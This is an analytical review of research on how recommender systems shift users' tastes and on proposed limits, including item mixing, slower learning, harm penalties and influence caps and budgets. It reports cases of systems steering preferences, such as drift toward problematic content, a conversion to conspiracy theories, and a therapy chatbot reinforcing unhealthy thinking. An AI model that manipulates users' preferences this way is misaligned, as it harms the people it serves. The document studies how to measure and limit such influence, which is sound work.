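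They argue that if the pool grows more slowly than that, the system must show at least one item infinitely often. This is true of a fixed pool but not of every slowly growing one. Suppose a system shows one item per step, always the newest, and new items arrive at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The tenth item then gets 21 showings and the thousandth gets 2,001. No item is shown infinitely often, but the number of showings per item has no upper limit, and later items are shown long enough for interest in them to become extreme. Their warning about slow growth still holds, because for growing pools they measure the largest change of interest in any item.

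The item pool was tested at three growth rates over 10,000 steps. It started with 100 items and either stayed at that size, grew with the square root of time to 600, or grew linearly to 50,100.

| Recommender | Fixed pool | Square-root growth | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and optimal oracle | Degenerates | Degenerates | Degenerates |
| Thompson sampling | Degenerates | Degenerates | Stops |
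| UCB | Degenerates | Stops, with a slight upward trend | Stops |
| Random | Degenerates | Stops | Stops |

None of these recommenders limits how often it shows an item, so adding new items helps only those that switch to them without being forced to. With five new items per step, UCB always has unseen items to try, so it never shows an item twice. The oracle ignores new items because the user likes her old favourites more.

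The result for the random recommender with square-root growth is probably due to the length of the run. By my calculation from the paper's settings, the recommender shows each original item about 130 times in 10,000 steps, which is too few to change interest much, but about 1,840 times in a million steps.

The limit would deprive the user of her favourites, since a song she loves would disappear after 50 plays. It also relies on the model's assumption that items are independent. If she likes topics rather than particular items, a new cycling video every day reinforces her interest in cycling as much as repeating the same video would. The limit would then have to apply to topics, and few platforms can keep adding new topics.

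### Mixing items to keep a taste in place

Dean and Morgenstern instead look for a mix of existing items whose effects on the user cancel out. Loss here means their sum of 1 − p(t)ᵀp(0) over time.

Suppose the user's taste points at 0° in a plane, and the catalogue has one item at 20° and another at −40°. If the system always shows the closer item, her taste moves to 20° and stays there. Each further step then adds 1 − cos 20° ≈ 0.06 to the loss, or about 60 per 1,000 steps.

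Under biased assimilation, the sideways pull of an item at angle φ from her taste is roughly proportional to sin 2φ, so the item at −40° pulls about one and a half times as hard as the one at 20°. The two pulls balance if the system shows the closer item 60.5% of the time and the other 39.5%. This balance is stable because, if her taste strays to 5°, the closer item's pull weakens and the other's strengthens, which brings her back.

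| Recommendations | Where her taste settles | Eventual loss per 1,000 steps | Eventual average affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer item only | 20° | 60 | 1.00 |
| Each item half of the time | Around −10° | 15 | 0.87 |
| Closer item 60.5% of the time | Around 0° | Close to 0 | 0.87 |

The table assumes that she becomes harder to influence over time. An even mix doesn't keep her taste in place, so variety alone is not enough. The balanced mix also gives the system less affinity, at 0.87 per showing, whereas the closer item starts at 0.94 and reaches 1 once her taste has moved.

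For any number of items and features, Dean and Morgenstern describe a mix by the matrix

Σ = α₁q₁q₁ᵀ + … + α_N q_N q_Nᵀ,

where αᵢ is the probability of showing item qᵢ. Before rescaling, the average effect of one showing is to multiply the user's taste by I + ηΣ, where I is the identity matrix and η her step size. This stretches some directions more than others. The direction it stretches most is the *dominant eigenvector* of Σ, and repeated showings turn her taste towards it. A designer who wants to keep her taste in place must therefore choose probabilities that make her initial taste the dominant direction.

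This is possible only if her taste lies between the items in the catalogue, meaning that it is a sum of positive multiples of them, with any item she dislikes counted as its opposite. The weights must also make her taste the dominant direction, not just one that the average update leaves unchanged. With two items in a plane, one on either side of her taste, the items must be less than 90° apart. If they are further apart, balanced pulls are unstable, and a small deviation grows.

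### What the logarithmic guarantee requires

Even with the right mix, each item shown moves the user a little. Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee therefore assumes that her step size at time t shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + s), where s is a constant. With high probability, the remaining loss per step is then also at most proportional to 1/(t + s), so the total loss grows at most logarithmically. Each tenfold increase in running time adds about the same amount to this bound.

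The constants in the guarantee are large. Its limit on the loss at a single step stays above 1 until t is about 29 times s, and s must also be large. The result therefore describes how the loss grows in the long run but gives little information about a user's first months.

If the user's step size η stays constant, her taste never settles. In the two-item example with η = 0.1, I estimate that her taste keeps wandering around 0° with a standard deviation of about 7°. The loss grows linearly, by about 7 per 1,000 steps, which is still far less than the 60 from always showing the closer item.

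The guarantee also requires the designer to know the user's initial taste. An error in this estimate adds a term that grows in proportion to time, so the loss no longer grows logarithmically. In the example, an error of 5° adds a loss of about 4 per 1,000 steps.

The trials used to learn a user's initial taste also change her present taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that noise-free ratings can at least distinguish the initial taste from similar ones, if the items shown cover every feature and the calculation accounts for their effect on the user. Noisy ratings take more trials, and Dean and Morgenstern leave that case to future work. With η = 0.1, ten trials of the item at 20° would move the user by 12°. The balanced mix will gradually bring her back if the designer correctly works out where she started, but it will hold her at 12° if the designer mistakes her present taste for her initial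 one.

Dean and Morgenstern designed the method to make a user's tastes converge to a chosen direction. It limits drift only when that direction is her initial taste, and it can equally well steer her toward a new one.

### Removing content or learning more slowly

Kalimeris and colleagues consider two remedies for problematic content, one of which is to remove it for all users. In their simulation, problematic items made up between 0.1% and 1% of a catalogue of 100,000, and the user was initially drawn to them. The chance of showing her one kept rising at every proportion tested, because ordinary items with similar features led the system towards them. Removing nine tenths of the problematic items therefore delays the rise but doesn't reverse it.

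The other remedy leaves the items in the catalogue and makes the system adjust more slowly to each user. The experiments compared a constant learning rate of 1 with two rates that fall every 20 steps and one that is lower for features with large weights in the user's profile. Slower learning reduced both the growth of the preference vector and the narrowing of recommendations. Over 200 steps, the learning rates in the faster-falling schedule add up to about 59, compared with 200 at the constant rate, so the system makes less than a third of its usual adjustment.

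This success comes partly from the model's assumption that the user's true preferences depend on the system's estimate, so slowing the estimate automatically slows her drift. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, by contrast, a system that learns nothing and keeps showing one item still moves her taste all the way to it. Slow learning limits drift only if it changes what the system shows. Slower learning also means the system takes longer to correct a wrong initial estimate or detect that she has changed her mind.

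### The Facebook experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They couldn't change the learning rate of a live system, so they lowered the ranking of videos that a classifier rated as likely to contain borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. The three-week experiment covered users for whom these videos had averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. The researchers multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 for a treatment group of 37,000 users and compared it with a control group of the same size.

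Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline video at first. The treatment group then saw progressively less than the control group, and its interactions with content of all kinds, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. (Facebook's summary for general readers gives the increase as 2%, without "up to".)

The experiment shows that a platform can reduce exposure to one kind of content without losing engagement, at least for heavily exposed users over three weeks. It doesn't show that the users' tastes changed, because it measured only what they saw and how much they interacted. The widening gap in exposure fits a feedback loop in which fewer showings lead to fewer clicks and then to still fewer showings, but that loop could run entirely through the recommender's records, without any change in tastes. Interactions may have risen because people comment more on other videos.

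A follow-up could test for drift by restoring the normal ranking and showing both groups the same sample of borderline videos. If the treatment changed users' tastes, the treated group should click on these videos less often than the control group.

### A penalty that changes nothing

A designer could add a penalty for harm to the system's objective instead of adjusting the ranking by hand. Chee and colleagues prove that this may have no effect if the system treats tastes as fixed. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but a user who ignores its recommendations may find them elsewhere. With fixed tastes, the system can reduce harm only by getting the user to click on a recommendation, so the best list is the one that gets the most clicks, however large the penalty.

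The penalty matters once the system accounts for how each choice shifts the user's profile. Chee and colleagues computed such a policy for simulated users whose starting profiles came from real film ratings, and compared it with the policy that would be best if tastes were fixed. For action films, this policy raised the long-run click rate from 77.8% to 81.0% and lowered the chance of choosing a harmful film from 7.1% to 5.5%. It also did better on both measures in the other four genres.

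However, this approach reduces harm partly by making harmless films more attractive to users, so it redirects drift rather than limiting it. It also needs an accurate model of how users change. A shortcut that alternates between choosing recommendations for the current profile and recalculating the profile can do arbitrarily badly, because it ignores the penalty whenever it chooses recommendations.

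### A cap and a budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting a system's influence directly. They compare the user's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ(t)], E_π₀[θ(t)]),

where θ(t) is her preference state and d a measure of distance. The system must keep Δ(t) below a cap δ_max at every step, and the sum of all Δ(t) within a budget B.

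Suppose that preferences lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the cap is 0.2 and the budget is 1 over 20 steps. If the system shifts the user by 0.2 once and 70% of the shift survives each step, the total is 0.2 + 0.14 + 0.098 + …, or about 0.67, which is within the budget. If the shift is permanent, it uses up the budget after five steps. The largest permanent shift the budget allows from the start is 0.05, or 0.025 if the same budget covers 40 steps. The budget therefore limits how long an influence lasts as well as how large it is, because a lasting interest that the system teaches someone counts against the budget at every step.

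Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. A system could move the user from 0.2 below the baseline to 0.2 above it in a single step without exceeding the cap. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare successive steps.

Averaging opinions before measuring the distance leaves a larger gap in the limit. In Rossi and colleagues' news example, a reader who starts out neutral ends up near 0.45 or −0.45 with equal probability. Her expected opinion is 0, the same as with random articles, so Δ is 0 and the recommender uses none of its allowed drift. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would close this gap.

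### When the baseline is wrong

An error in the baseline looks exactly like influence. Suppose that the designer's estimate of where the user would be without the system is too low by 0.1 at every step. A system that leaves her alone then appears to shift her by 0.1 each time and uses up its budget of 1 after ten steps. To stay within the budget for all 20 steps, it would have to push her at least halfway towards the false baseline on average, so the safeguard would cause the influence it was supposed to prevent.

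Even if the baseline is correct, keeping a user close to it can be bad for her. Suppose that without the system, a user's interest in gambling would grow from 0 to 1 over the 20 steps. A system that kept her interest at 0 would exceed the cap at the fifth step and the budget at the sixth. To stay within the cap, it would have to let her interest reach at least 0.8 by the end. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. They suggest choosing the baseline to suit the context, such as a human tutor for an educational system.

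### Does holding people in place stop them from growing?

Limits on drift also restrict changes that people would welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which can change what a person values. An assistant that anchors someone to her present values may keep her from such experiences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

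Tomašev and colleagues found in simulations that stronger anchoring to past preferences made people worse off, and they suggest that updating the reference point often can offset part of the harm. But frequent updates weaken the limit on drift. If a system may move a taste by 2° from a reference point that it resets every month, it can move the taste by 24° in a year without breaking that limit.

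Another reply is to ask whether the user endorses the change afterwards. Kanwal and Tran require that, looking back, she not prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. On its own, Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories would pass this test, just as it passes when judged by his final preferences. They also require that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences, which would rule out Bob's conversion if the conspiracy theories are false. This second requirement would not help with a change of taste that involves no factual error, where the outcome again depends on the cap, the budget and the choice of baseline.

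Carroll and colleagues' stricter test, which requires acceptance by every possible version of the user, would often rule out welcome growth too. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

A third approach lets the user choose the direction of drift. *Compass* (2026), a tool for social media feeds, lets her name a kind of content and mark it "See More" or "Avoid". The tool then asks for brief reactions to relevant videos, so she doesn't have to specify every detail in advance. A user who wants to become interested in science can ask for more of it, and a limit on drift could exempt changes she has requested. But the tool also suggests new preferences based on patterns it detects, and those patterns may already reflect the feed's influence on her.
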